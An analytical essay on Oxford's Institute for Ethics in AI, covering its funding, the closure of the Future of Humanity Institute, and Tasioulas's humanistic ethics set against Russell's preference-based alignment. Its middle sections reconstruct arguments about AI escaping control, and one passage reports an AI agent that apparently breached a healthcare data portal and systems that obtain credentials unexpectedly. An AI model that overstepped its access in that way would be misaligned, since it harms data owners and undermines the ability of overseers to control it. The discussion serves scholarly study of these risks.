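# The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI and its stance on catastrophic AI risk

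## The institute, its money and the idea of existential risk

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The university announced it in June 2019 alongside a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone. The institute's first academic team formed in 2020. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists there study privacy, human rights, trust in machines, AI in social care and the effect of AI on people's ability to reason for themselves. John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law and human rights, directed the institute from 2020 to 2025. Edward Harcourt, who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind, has directed it since.

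For almost two decades Oxford was also home to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which sat in the same faculty and closed in 2024. Its researchers studied the possibility that advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, and many of them thought that preventing this deserved priority over most other work. The leading voices at the Institute for Ethics in AI treat AI mainly as a question of human flourishing, rights and democratic control, and several of them have resisted the view that preventing extinction should come first. Whether they are right depends on arguments about value, forecasting and what living people owe to those not yet born.

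### From announcement to building

The University of Oxford first argued for the institute by analogy with medicine. In *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, it wrote that the humanities had helped guide the debate on medical ethics thirty years earlier and could now offer an ethical framework for machine intelligence, the automation of work and the spread of algorithms.

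Peter Millican, a professor of philosophy at Oxford, started the work before the institute had a director or staff. He convened a series of Ethics in AI seminars, and the first three, in late 2019 and early 2020, drew more than 350 students and academics from over 30 departments, according to the *Ethics in AI* page of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He wanted an institute partly because the many people at Oxford working on AI and its effects were scattered across departments and centres and often did not know about each other.

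Millican's description of the dangers is the closest the institute has to a founding text on risk. Over the previous decade, he wrote, concerns about AI had "moved from the fantasy of 'Terminator' to reality", and many "more immediate" anxieties had joined the fear of killer robots. He listed disruption to employment and transport, algorithms that learn from biased data and feed into financial, legal or medical decisions, and the use of AI with social media to sell products, stir up factions or fix an election. He raised the older fear at the start of the paragraph, without dismissing it or discussing it further. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, although the Oxford centre best known for both subjects belonged to his own faculty.

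Tasioulas became the first director in 2020. He came from King's College London, and his best-known work was on human rights, which he understands as moral rights that people have simply because they are human. Birkbeck's *Oxford Launches Institute for Ethics in AI with Team of Philosophers* lists his initial team as three philosophy professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two graduate students. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), he said the larger plan was for the humanities to talk with the arts on one side and with science and technology on the other. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt was also involved from the beginning, and the institute calls him its "founding architect".

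In 2025 the Institute for Ethics in AI moved into its permanent home, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. In its statement on the move, the institute named healthcare, education, work and democracy as areas that AI now shapes, warned that AI too often reproduces human biases, and asked what it means to be human in the era of AI. The list is close to Millican's from five years before, with social care and copyright added, and again omits extinction and loss of control.

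Tasioulas stepped down in September 2025. In November, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports reported in *Sexual harassment at Oxford* (2025) that he had left to return to his native Australia. The post was about a press article on harassment at Oxford that mentioned him. Tasioulas denies the allegations and said he would take legal action. He is an honorary professorial fellow at Melbourne Law School, and the institute no longer lists him among its staff.

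Harcourt took over as interim director for a twelve-month term. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*, he is a professor of philosophy at Oxford and was a director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British public funder for those subjects, from 2018 to 2022, where he helped to develop a programme on responsible AI. He still had "Interim" in his title on 20 March 2026, when he published a short comment piece for the university, Harcourt (2026), *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*. By the summer, both the University of Oxford's profile of him, *What AI is asking us about ourselves*, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* page called him Director.

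### What the gift paid for, and who objected

When Oxford announced a £150 million gift in 2019, most of what it described was a building, the Schwarzman Centre, though some headlines gave the impression that the money was for studying AI. The centre brings together seven humanities subjects, from English and history to music and theology, with a new library, a 500-seat concert hall, a 250-seat auditorium and exhibition space. The institute is one of its many occupants. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) reported that the gift would also create academic posts and scholarships, some of them for students from disadvantaged backgrounds. The university's announcement gave no separate figure for the institute, so the total is a poor guide to the institute's research budget. Schwarzman has since added to the gift, which totalled £185 million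 by the time of the 2025 move.

The worries about AI that Schwarzman described to the Associated Press were social and political. "It could destabilize society if it happens too fast," he said. *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* (Kirka, 2019) also reported his fear of high unemployment. He compared AI with the internet, which he said computer scientists had built because they found it fun and interesting, without thinking enough about cyberbullying, fake news and the consequences for democracy. Governments, he said, were similarly unprepared for AI. He had already given $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a college of computing with a similar brief.

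Within months, a campaign called Oxford Against Schwarzman opposed the gift in an open letter, which said the university would build the centre "with the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". When the student newspaper Cherwell first reported on the letter, it had 42 signatories, including academics, students, local councillors and activist groups. By November more than 100 had signed, according to Cherwell's *'Oxford Against Schwarzman' anticipates billionaire's arrival with new call to action* (2019). The main target was Blackstone. Yale Daily News quoted the letter's charge that the money came from some of the century's "most socially and ecologically destructive practices". United Nations rapporteurs had criticised the firm's conduct as a landlord because they thought it might breach human rights by worsening housing insecurity and evictions, as the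 student paper The Oxford Blue recalled in *The Oxford History of Donations and the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*. Cherwell added that Schwarzman was a long-time supporter of Donald Trump. The signatories also objected to putting up a grand new building while existing staff were on insecure contracts.

Opponents also objected to how Oxford had made the decision. The Isis' *Too Close for Comfort* (2019) sets out the letter's demand for "new transparent and democratic procedures" for donations. In a 2020 statement reprinted in Workers' Weekly, a communist party paper, the campaign said that the university had placed the negotiations and its internal ethical review under non-disclosure agreements. It also said that the university had told the press about the building before consulting faculty boards, at a time when academics were busy marking final exams. This is the opponents' partisan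 account, but the objection about procedure has some force against an institute whose first director later argued that fair procedures matter as well as good outcomes.

The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, replied through the Guardian by asking whether her critics really thought Oxford should turn down "the biggest gift in modern times", one that would allow hundreds of academics and thousands of students to do new work in the humanities. Her reply addressed the gift's benefits but not the complaint about secrecy, and it left the complaint about Blackstone largely unanswered.

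The institute has few documented safeguards for its academic independence. The 2019 announcement neither bars the donor from influencing appointments or choosing research topics nor gives him the power to do so. It does place the institute within the Faculty of Philosophy, an ordinary academic department, rather than establishing it as a free-standing foundation. The notice of Harcourt's appointment mentions a "secure foundation in independent research" as an aim rather than a rule.

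Although Schwarzman's gift explains why the institute exists, it is weak evidence about why its members hold their views. His worries about jobs, fake news and democracy closely resemble the institute's agenda, but they resemble Millican's list just as closely, and Millican was describing topics that researchers all over Oxford had already taken up. A university that founded an AI ethics institute in 2019 without a billionaire's money would probably have chosen much the same topics.

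The institute also has funders other than Schwarzman. AI2050, a programme of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, funded a project by Tasioulas and the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore on a "humanistic ethics" of AI, according to *John Tasioulas*, a profile by the think tank RUSI. The project aimed to propose new human rights for the age of AI, write guidelines for developers, and find ways AI could help citizens deliberate. The project page, Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, also lists a 2023 Sunday Times article by Tasioulas and Shadbolt, "Time is running out: six ways to contain AI", whose title suggests that they do not think AI is harmless. The institute's team page lists a McCord chair and a scholarship from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which point to further backers. The Cosmos Institute supports the institute's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI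 Lab), according to *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab* from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

### Extinction, catastrophe and some other terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The definition therefore includes the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny, even one that killed no one.

Scholars define existential risk differently. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, the philosophers Karina Vold and Daniel Harris (2021) found that nearly everyone in the field includes extinction and most include other outcomes too. Some add the collapse of civilisation, and others add suffering on an astronomical scale. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly they affect them). Existential risks rank highest on both,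 affecting all or almost all future generations and causing death or a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or the collapse of self-government, whether or not humanity recovers. Today's nuclear arsenals could cause a catastrophe, but experts consider extinction fairly unlikely because the explosions themselves would not reach everyone. Extinction would have to come indirectly, over years, as land became uninhabitable and food ran short. Vold and Harris apply the same distinction between direct and indirect risks to AI.

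The difference between catastrophe and extinction matters for understanding the institute's position fairly. Someone can believe that AI might help to wreck democracy or start a pandemic and still think that extinction is the wrong focus for the subject.

Four more terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that equals or surpasses the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they depend on. People could lose control to a collection of fairly ordinary systems, without any superintelligence, and a system could be perfectly aligned with the intentions of someone who means harm.

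### Three reasons to think AI an existential threat

Vold and Harris wrote their chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, whose editor, Carissa Véliz, is an associate professor at the institute. They examine the control problem, an AI arms race and the weaponisation of AI. They spend most of the chapter on the control problem because it is the only one of the three that AI newly introduces. Other technologies, above all nuclear weapons, have already started arms races and armed people who meant harm.

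Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had each defended the control argument at book length, but Vold and Harris thought that neither had laid it out step by step. Their reconstruction goes roughly like this:

1. Someone could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other kind of intelligence.
2. If a system has that advantage over human beings, they may be unable to control it.
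3. So someone could build an AI system that human beings cannot control.
4. How capable a system is and what goals it has are logically independent of each other.
5. So someone could build a system that is beyond human control and has goals at odds with human values.
6. AI systems are likely to converge on certain intermediate goals that are bad for humans.
7. So someone could build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

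The usual support for step 1 is the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and so on. Critics reply that returns might diminish, resources might run out, or every kind of mind might face some limit on the complexity it can handle. Vold and Harris conclude that an explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible. They add that more recent versions of the argument don't depend on one, since a narrow system in charge of something critical enough, such as stock markets or military decisions, might already be dangerous.

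Step 2 relies on a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Vold and Harris also point to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that its engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret.

Step 4 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Several writers find it absurd that a superintelligent machine would pursue a stupid goal, and some think it would be wise enough to be good. The reply is that "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and that this skill does not determine the end. David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" supports this reply, because it implies that a machine could know every fact about the world and still reach no moral conclusion. The obvious solution is to give the machine good goals from the start, but Vold and Harris explain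 that this is hard because people disagree about values, state them badly, and hold some that they ought to give up.

Step 6, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains how a system with odd goals becomes dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computing power, so systems with very different final goals may all try to acquire them. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine tasked with making paperclips takes over the resources that people need to live. In Russell's example, a machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans finds a fast chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Neither machine acts out of malice, a point Vold and Harris stress because critics often accuse the argument of assuming human-like malice.

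The conclusion is only that dangerous systems are possible, which is not enough to rank the danger against others. Vold and Harris themselves call the risk a "(very) low probability" one. They think it depends on what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how much it could change in the physical world, and that it is indirect, since people die in these stories as a side effect. I think the real disagreement with the institute's critics of existential risk is over this ranking. Hardly anyone needs to deny step 7, but the critics can deny that the probability is high enough, or the stakes special enough, to put extinction first.

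The arms-race argument applies to ordinary AI systems too. Suppose that a safety mechanism can only be added late in a system's development, or that it makes the system slower. A team with a comfortable lead can accept the delay, but a team in a close race would lose the lead to a rival if it stopped, so each team has a reason to skimp on safety. Talk of a race can also make governments see each other as enemies. AI could also upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that the other cannot find. If AI made it possible to track submarines, a first strike might start to look attractive, and a false belief that a rival had such a system could be enough to cause panic. Vold and Harris treat all of these as indirect risks, some of which might not lead to extinction.

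Their weaponisation category includes people who use AI to attack infrastructure or design a virus, weapons systems that malfunction, and autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of these could kill enormous numbers of people, but they would need a longer chain of events to count as existential, and AI would be only one link in it.

Parts of the chapter, which dates from 2021, are now out of date. Vold and Harris wrote that existing AI systems were limited to specific domains, and they were unsure whether the tricks by which simple systems gamed their instructions were evidence about more advanced ones. In October 2026 Shadbolt, now the institute's Distinguished Senior Scientist, discussed systems that might cheat, hack or obtain credentials in ways their developers had not expected. His interviewer, Shao, gave the recent example of an OpenAI agent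 that had reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system (*AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, 2026). Such an incident is far less serious than extinction, but it makes the premise about unintended behaviour less hypothetical.

### The two centres that closed

When Oxford announced the institute, its Faculty of Philosophy already had two centres for questions of this kind. FHI began in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology entrepreneur James Martin, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom ran it throughout its 19 years. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how it moved from the ethics of human enhancement to the study of threats to humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger from AI to wide public attention, and FHI researchers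 were among the first to do both experimental and theoretical work on alignment. Others worked on pandemics and AI policy, and the Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of FHI.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was the more conventionally academic of the two. It studied how to do the most good with limited resources, and in particular longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern, or the main one, when we decide what to do now. Ough calls it "less zany than FHI". Its staff included William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

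FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff's closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, which had frozen their fundraising and hiring in late 2020. The university said only that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided to close this one, and it acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the reason he heard was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. He said he had asked whether the closure was connected to a racist email he wrote in 1996 and published with an apology in January 2023, and was told it was not. Oxford has not contradicted him. The university had suspended and investigated him over the email, then told him it did not consider him a racist.

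This followed a long quarrel between FHI and the faculty about how to run a research centre. FHI wanted to hire fast and cared little for journal articles, while the faculty moved slowly and valued peer-reviewed papers. Some of FHI's own senior staff criticised it too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and another senior researcher, on resigning in 2021, criticised Bostrom's management. Ough heard far more from FHI's side than from the faculty's, whose chair declined to comment. Even so, his account gives little support to the idea that Oxford closed FHI because the university rejected existential risk as a subject.

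Within four months the university announced the HAI Lab, in the same faculty. Ough assumes that Oxford meant it to replace FHI, with new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. This is a plausible guess based on the timing and the resemblance between the two.

GPI closed in 2025. Some of its line of work has moved to the London School of Economics, which has a new Global Priorities Research Group with $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures. Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that one of the group's two leaders, Andreas Mogensen, had recently come from Oxford, and that the group will focus mainly on philosophical research on the largest challenges from transformative AI.

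In 2019 an AI ethics institute could write mostly about bias, privacy and democracy and leave extinction to colleagues in the same faculty. By 2025 these closures had ended that division of labour, so the institute's omission of extinction now looks more like a decision about priorities, even if nobody there deliberately made one.

### Who speaks for the institute

An institutional statement, a director's view, a staff member's paper and a guest's talk are different kinds of evidence of a stance. The statement on the 2025 move is the strongest evidence of an official position because it comes from the institute as a body, but it is also publicity for a new building and commits the institute to very little. A director's essays contain more argument. In his March 2026 comment, for instance, Harcourt argued that criticism of AI can become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values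 these systems embody. Such views carry extra weight because a director influences hiring and programmes, but they do not bind his colleagues.

A paper by a member of staff is evidence only of what that person thinks. The team page lists researchers in criminal law, moral philosophy, computing and the sociology of the family, and there is no reason to expect them to agree about superintelligence. A guest's talk is weaker evidence of the institute's position, since it shows only that someone there thought the speaker worth hearing. Vold and Harris's chapter calls for the same caution, because although Véliz edited the handbook it appeared in, handbook editors commission surveys of views they do not hold.

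Shadbolt told Shao in an interview that he was not primarily focused on existential risks from hypothetical superintelligence. He was still concerned that AI could be misused to develop biological weapons, that systems could pursue their goals in unexpected ways, and that advanced AI could become hard for humans to control. He also wanted researchers to keep studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable versions of themselves. Good's 1965 argument centres on this process.

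## Humanistic ethics and the case against maximising preferences

The fullest philosophical argument behind the institute's priorities is *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022), an essay by its first director in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Tasioulas argued that many of the people who build AI rely on a poor moral theory, and he sketched a better one. The same issue included a piece by Stuart Russell, whose book Tasioulas criticised. Tasioulas wrote little about extinction in the essay, but two years later he and the Stanford political theorist Josiah Ober used much the same moral theory to explain why they think people overrate the danger.

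### How ethics gets smaller

Tasioulas thinks ethics is about what makes a human life go well and what we owe to others, including animals and perhaps nature. Almost any decision about AI raises at least one of these questions. But he writes that people who discuss AI often use the word "ethics" much more narrowly, partly because big technology companies have shaped the field to protect their commercial ambitions.

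They may reduce it to fairness between groups, for instance by asking whether facial recognition works worse on darker skin. Tasioulas thinks this matters a great deal, but a company could fix the bias and still face the question of whether anyone should use facial recognition at all, given people's right to privacy. Using a program to rank job applicants might be disrespectful to all of them, even if it treats every group alike.

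Others reduce ethics to personal conduct and leave out institutions. Tasioulas suggests in an endnote that effective altruism is an example, and calls its effect conservative. Whether to pass a law is also an ethical question, about justice and personal freedom, but many people treat law as a separate subject because they assume that only conscience and public opinion should enforce ethical norms. Tasioulas makes a similar point against Kate Crawford, founder of the AI Now Institute, who urged people to "focus less on ethics and more on power". She criticises power by appealing to equality, justice and democracy, which are ethical values or need ethical values to defend them.

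Someone worried about extinction could accept all of this. Killing everyone would be morally wrong under both the broad and narrow definitions, and people who want binding laws on advanced AI already agree that ethics extends to legislation. The disagreement begins with the moral theory that Tasioulas finds in the field.

### Preferences and the Roman lions

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that most satisfies people's preferences in total. Tasioulas suspects that it is close to "a default position among leading actors in the AI field". AI scientists work with data, think of rationality as optimisation and trust quantitative methods, so a theory based on finding out what people want and maximising it looks familiar to them. He compares them with the cobblers and shipbuilders of Plato's day, who overrated how far their expertise reached. He called the outlook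 "crude" in *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*, a University of Oxford profile of him. He thinks economists and governments reach a similar view by treating wealth as a measurable stand-in for satisfied preferences.

His main example is Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of machines more capable than humans. Russell restated its principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. He calls the formal version an assistance game.

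One book is weak evidence that a view is the default. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers more support, as it concludes that preference-based approaches dominate both the theory and practice of alignment. But describing one person's values as preferences commits someone to much less than believing that the right act maximises everyone's total preference satisfaction. For example, an engineer can train a chatbot on users' ratings without holding any theory of right and wrong.

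Russell's position is somewhere in between. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says he prefers the word "preferences" to "values" because it "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". By preferences he means a ranking of whole possible futures, which can include a wish for fair courts or for other people not to suffer. But when he turns from one person to many, he uses utilitarian tools. His slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) start from a result by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a machine serving several people maximises a weighted sum of their preferences. So Tasioulas is right about the field's vocabulary and has a fair case about Russell, but he has not shown that most AI researchers are utilitarians.

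His most vivid objection is that adding up preferences can override rights. He asks why a few Christians shouldn't be fed to the lions if enough bloodthirsty Romans want to watch. Even if each victim's wish to live counts 10,000 times as much as a spectator's wish to watch, a crowd of 50,000 outweighs three victims. Giving the victims more weight only raises the number of spectators needed to outweigh them, whereas a right not to be killed holds whatever the size of the crowd.

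Russell's slides propose to "zero out" preferences that come from sadism, envy or pride, so the spectators' wish to see Christians thrown to the lions would count for nothing. But this filter only helps when the majority has such motives. Suppose 50,000 commuters would each like a tunnel to open a month early, and three workers will die in the rush to finish it. None of the commuters is a sadist, but the sum of preferences still favours the majority. The decision to exclude sadistic preferences also can't be derived from a list of what people want. This is Tasioulas's deeper objection. He holds that ethics has to ask what our preferences should be, and he thinks Russell reaches that question only in the last few pages of his book.

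A better utilitarian reply is to defend rights as rules. A state that killed people whenever doing so seemed to satisfy more preferences would frighten everyone, and its officials would often miscalculate. Firm rights would probably satisfy more preferences over time. This defence handles most real cases, including the arena and probably the tunnel. But it can't give Tasioulas a right that would still hold if firm rights satisfied fewer preferences over time.

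He also objects that many preferences are prejudiced or ill-informed. If a machine takes preferences as given, it counts the majority's racism or sexism too. Some utilitarians would count only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts. That helps a patient who refuses a drug because she misread the label, but it helps less with prejudice, which can persist even in well-informed people.

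Finally, people adapt their preferences to oppression. A woman whose family never let her go to school may have stopped wanting an education, and a machine that gives her only what she asks for would leave the injustice in place. Russell (2022) shares much of this worry. In *If We Succeed*, his essay in the same issue of Daedalus, he warned that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. He listed this among the open research problems, whereas Tasioulas thinks it shows that preferences were the wrong foundation.

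By 2026 people within AI research were making similar criticisms. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference could override. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that many of the datasets developers use to teach models human preferences contain largely nonsensical conversations, and that raters have to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. If so, part of the field is not measuring what people want, a more basic failure than the one Tasioulas had in mind.

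### Plural values, procedures and participation

Tasioulas calls his alternative humanistic ethics because it draws on the arts and humanities to understand parts of moral life that he thinks natural science and mainstream economics miss. Its three features are pluralism about values, attention to procedures as well as outcomes, and participation.

Pluralism means that no single value underlies the rest. A good life can include achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, fairness, charity and the common good. Tasioulas denies that human rights, his own speciality, could be the master concept, because AI damages the environment in ways that go beyond human interests, and because mercy matters although nobody has a right to it. Trustworthiness can't be the master concept either, since a system deserves trust only if it respects other values.

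He adds that values can be incommensurable, meaning that sometimes neither of two options is better, but they are not equally good either. He gives the example of choosing a career. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there need not be a single best career for them, only several that are no worse than each other. If teaching and journalism were two of these and were equally good, a small pay rise for journalists would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang has also written about what such cases mean for AI. If these cases are common, a machine that searches for the single best option will often be looking for something that does not exist.

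In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and they regard unwanted variation between judges as a fault that algorithms could reduce. Tasioulas replies that a judge also has to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. Two judges can reasonably weigh these things differently, so some variation between them is legitimate.

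To show why procedures matter, Tasioulas compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Patients want the most accurate diagnosis, and it matters little whether a doctor or a machine produces it. A robot judge might be less biased than a human one, but he thinks we would still lose something, because citizens would no longer be judging one another under a law they share and nobody could hold the judge to account. He later built on this idea to propose a human right to a human decision.

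A preference utilitarian can answer that if people want human judges, that preference counts too. But on that view, human judges should be replaced once enough taxpayers prefer a cheaper court. Tasioulas needs human judges to have value even then, and in the essay he supports this claim mostly by appeal to intuition.

The value of participation explains what is wrong with a government putting a happiness drug in the water supply, since everyone would feel good without having done anything. Tasioulas holds that well-being consists mainly in successful engagement with worthwhile pursuits, and that for most people work is one of the main places to find them. He cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that machines could one day take over around 30 percent of work activities in 60 percent of occupations. A universal basic income would replace the lost wages but not the achievement, unless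 most people who lost their jobs could soon find as much fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion. If they can't, he would rather use AI to make jobs safer and more interesting than to abolish them.

Tasioulas makes the same case for politics, where taking part in decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal citizens. He notes with concern a poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. A preference utilitarian has to count that result in favour of the change, whereas Tasioulas can say that the majority would be giving up something valuable.

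### AGI and the question of dignity

Most of the essay is about narrow AI, meaning systems that do limited tasks such as recognising faces. Tasioulas focuses on it because he thinks that there is serious doubt whether AGI will arrive in the foreseeable future, that its advocates have a faulty idea of intelligence, and that the subject often distracts from more immediate questions.

The doubt about timing was common in 2022, and Russell partly shared it. He wrote in the same issue that AGI was not close and that more data and computing power would probably not be enough to reach it. But he drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because the incentives to build it were so large, researchers ought to ask what would happen if they succeeded. AI systems have since become far more general, which weakens Tasioulas's first reason.

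Tasioulas thinks Russell's idea of intelligence is impoverished. Russell means only skill at reaching goals, so even Bostrom's paperclip machine could count as superintelligent, but Tasioulas argues that an intelligent being also judges which ends are worth pursuing.

Tasioulas does think that imagining AGI can be useful, because it raises the questions of where dignity, the inherent value of each human being, comes from and how it relates to the value of non-human beings. He explores them through Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator, Klara, is a solar-powered "Artificial Friend". Klara speculates that what makes a person special is the love others have for them. Tasioulas finds this circular, since other people's love can give us value only if those people already have value. It would also leave unloved people without dignity. Some religious thinkers avoid the problem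 by grounding dignity in God's equal love for everyone, but he thinks this has serious metaphysical and ethical difficulties. He leaves open whether a naturalistic account can do better.

Even if one can, other beings might have a dignity of their own. We already struggle to fit the value of animals into our ethics, having long treated them as things to use. AGI would make the problem worse because we rank human dignity above that of other creatures largely for our rational capacities, and a machine might share those capacities. Tasioulas calls it "highly speculative" to work out the place of such machines now. For the foreseeable future, he says, we should fit AI into a culture that respects people and animals.

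This is the closest he comes to a theory of AGI, and it is almost entirely about how we should treat the machine. He mentions the worry that AI might escape human control when he introduces Russell's book, but moves on to Russell's ethics without answering it. That fits his warning, in an interview with the Blog of the APA the same year, against philosophical speculations that "escape the orbit of the feasible". But in the same interview he named climate change and nuclear proliferation as "other existential challenges" that democratic publics should address alongside those of AI.

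### Aristotle in Athens

The Lyceum Project grounded these ideas in Aristotle and brought them to a bigger audience. Its white paper, Ober and Tasioulas (2024), *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, came out on 17 June 2024. According to the project's announcement in the Blog of the APA, *The Lyceum Project* (2024), utilitarian and rights-based thinking had often dominated the debate, and people had neglected Aristotle's ideas. Three days after the paper came out, over 440 people met at the Athens Conservatory, near the site of Aristotle's school, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, spoke and backed holding a global AI ethics conference in Athens every year. Another speaker was Brendan McCord, chair of the Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund the event. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he asked whether AI would weaken human autonomy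 through "disempowering, centralizing forces". The Institute for Ethics in AI organised the conference and publicised the white paper, so the paper is better evidence of an institutional outlook than the Daedalus essay, but only Ober and Tasioulas signed it.

Ober and Tasioulas start from the view that people are rational, social animals who use language, and that they flourish by exercising those capacities. A political community exists to make this possible for every member, which, they argue, requires a far more participatory democracy than today's. AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that help people flourish in this way. At work, for example, a tool should enhance what a nurse or plumber does. They doubt that games could replace such jobs for most people, because putting a ball in a hole is a trivial end however much skill it takes.

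Ober and Tasioulas reject Aristotle's views on women and slavery, and they turn his defence of slavery into a warning about AGI. Aristotle described the "natural slave" as a living tool with enough reason to follow instructions but not enough to choose worthwhile ends. He remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. He also admitted that an observer could not tell a natural slave from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that he convinced himself such people existed because his ideal city needed their labour. They argue that a company that built a machine with human reason and put it to work would repeat his mistake, so we should not try to create AGI, and if we did, we could not morally use it as a tool.

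This position is radical because it rejects the stated goal of much of the industry. Many people who fear extinction also want companies to stop building AGI, so the two groups could support the same ban for different reasons.

Ober and Tasioulas call the fear of extinction "rather far-fetched" in their introduction, but their later discussion is more careful. There they accept that malicious people using AI are a serious threat. They say the worry about AI itself escaping control "cannot be dismissed" but is "seriously over-hyped" compared with the dangers to justice, democracy and work. They think this worry depends on doubtful forecasts and often on utilitarianism, sometimes with the further assumption that people thousands of years from now count as much as people alive today. They also doubt that a true AGI would be so "morally obtuse" as to kill everyone to make paperclips.

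That last doubt comes from their reading of Aristotle. Russell quotes the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends, but about means", as an early version of the idea of rationality used in AI. Ober and Tasioulas reply that Aristotle called skill with means alone "cleverness" and thought that practical reason also evaluates ends. They may well be right about Aristotle, and about how we ought to use the word "intelligence". But the danger Russell describes comes from cleverness. A machine that was extremely good at getting results but unable to judge its aims would be just as dangerous if it fell short of Aristotle's standard.

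Their own theory also makes it hard to be confident that a full AGI would behave well, even if it did not care about making paperclips. They argue that human morality is rooted in human nature and that a being with a different nature would have a different morality. Their example is the Olympian gods, whose conduct is often "morally grotesque" by human standards. They also think an AGI would be unlikely to have a human nature.

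### Whether the fear of losing control needs utilitarianism

In *If We Succeed*, Russell gives a short version of the control argument that Vold and Harris reconstructed. He argues that disaster requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't state completely what they want from it.

This argument doesn't depend on adding up welfare. It works just as well, perhaps better, if we replace "what people want" with "people's rights" or "human flourishing". Ober and Tasioulas argue that values are plural, hard to quantify and impossible to reduce to rules. If they are right, writing those values into a machine's objective is even harder than Russell supposed, so humanistic ethics gives us another reason to worry.

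Humanistic ethics also explains well why losing control of AI would be bad. People can't flourish if AI kills them, and they no longer govern themselves if they can't correct or stop the systems they depend on. Ober and Tasioulas go some way towards accepting this. They support international rules that would bind even unwilling states, partly because AI may endanger "collective self-government by citizens".

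Other writers worry about control without relying on utilitarianism. Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026) calls for a superintelligence in the humanist tradition that keeps people "unequivocally in control", and says we must avoid systems that can endlessly change their own purposes. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* includes the demand that AI systems always remain legal objects and never acquire rights. Ober and Tasioulas disagree, because they think a true AGI would very likely have moral status and might have rights. A project to control it would therefore look like slavery, so they think we should not build it.

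Another of Russell's fears fits humanistic ethics better than it fits his own framework. He imagines people becoming "lotus eaters" who grow feebler as machines take over running civilisation. If people come to prefer this, anyone who wants to maximise preferences has trouble explaining what went wrong, unless they favour the preferences people used to have. Tasioulas can say that these people have stopped taking part in their own lives.

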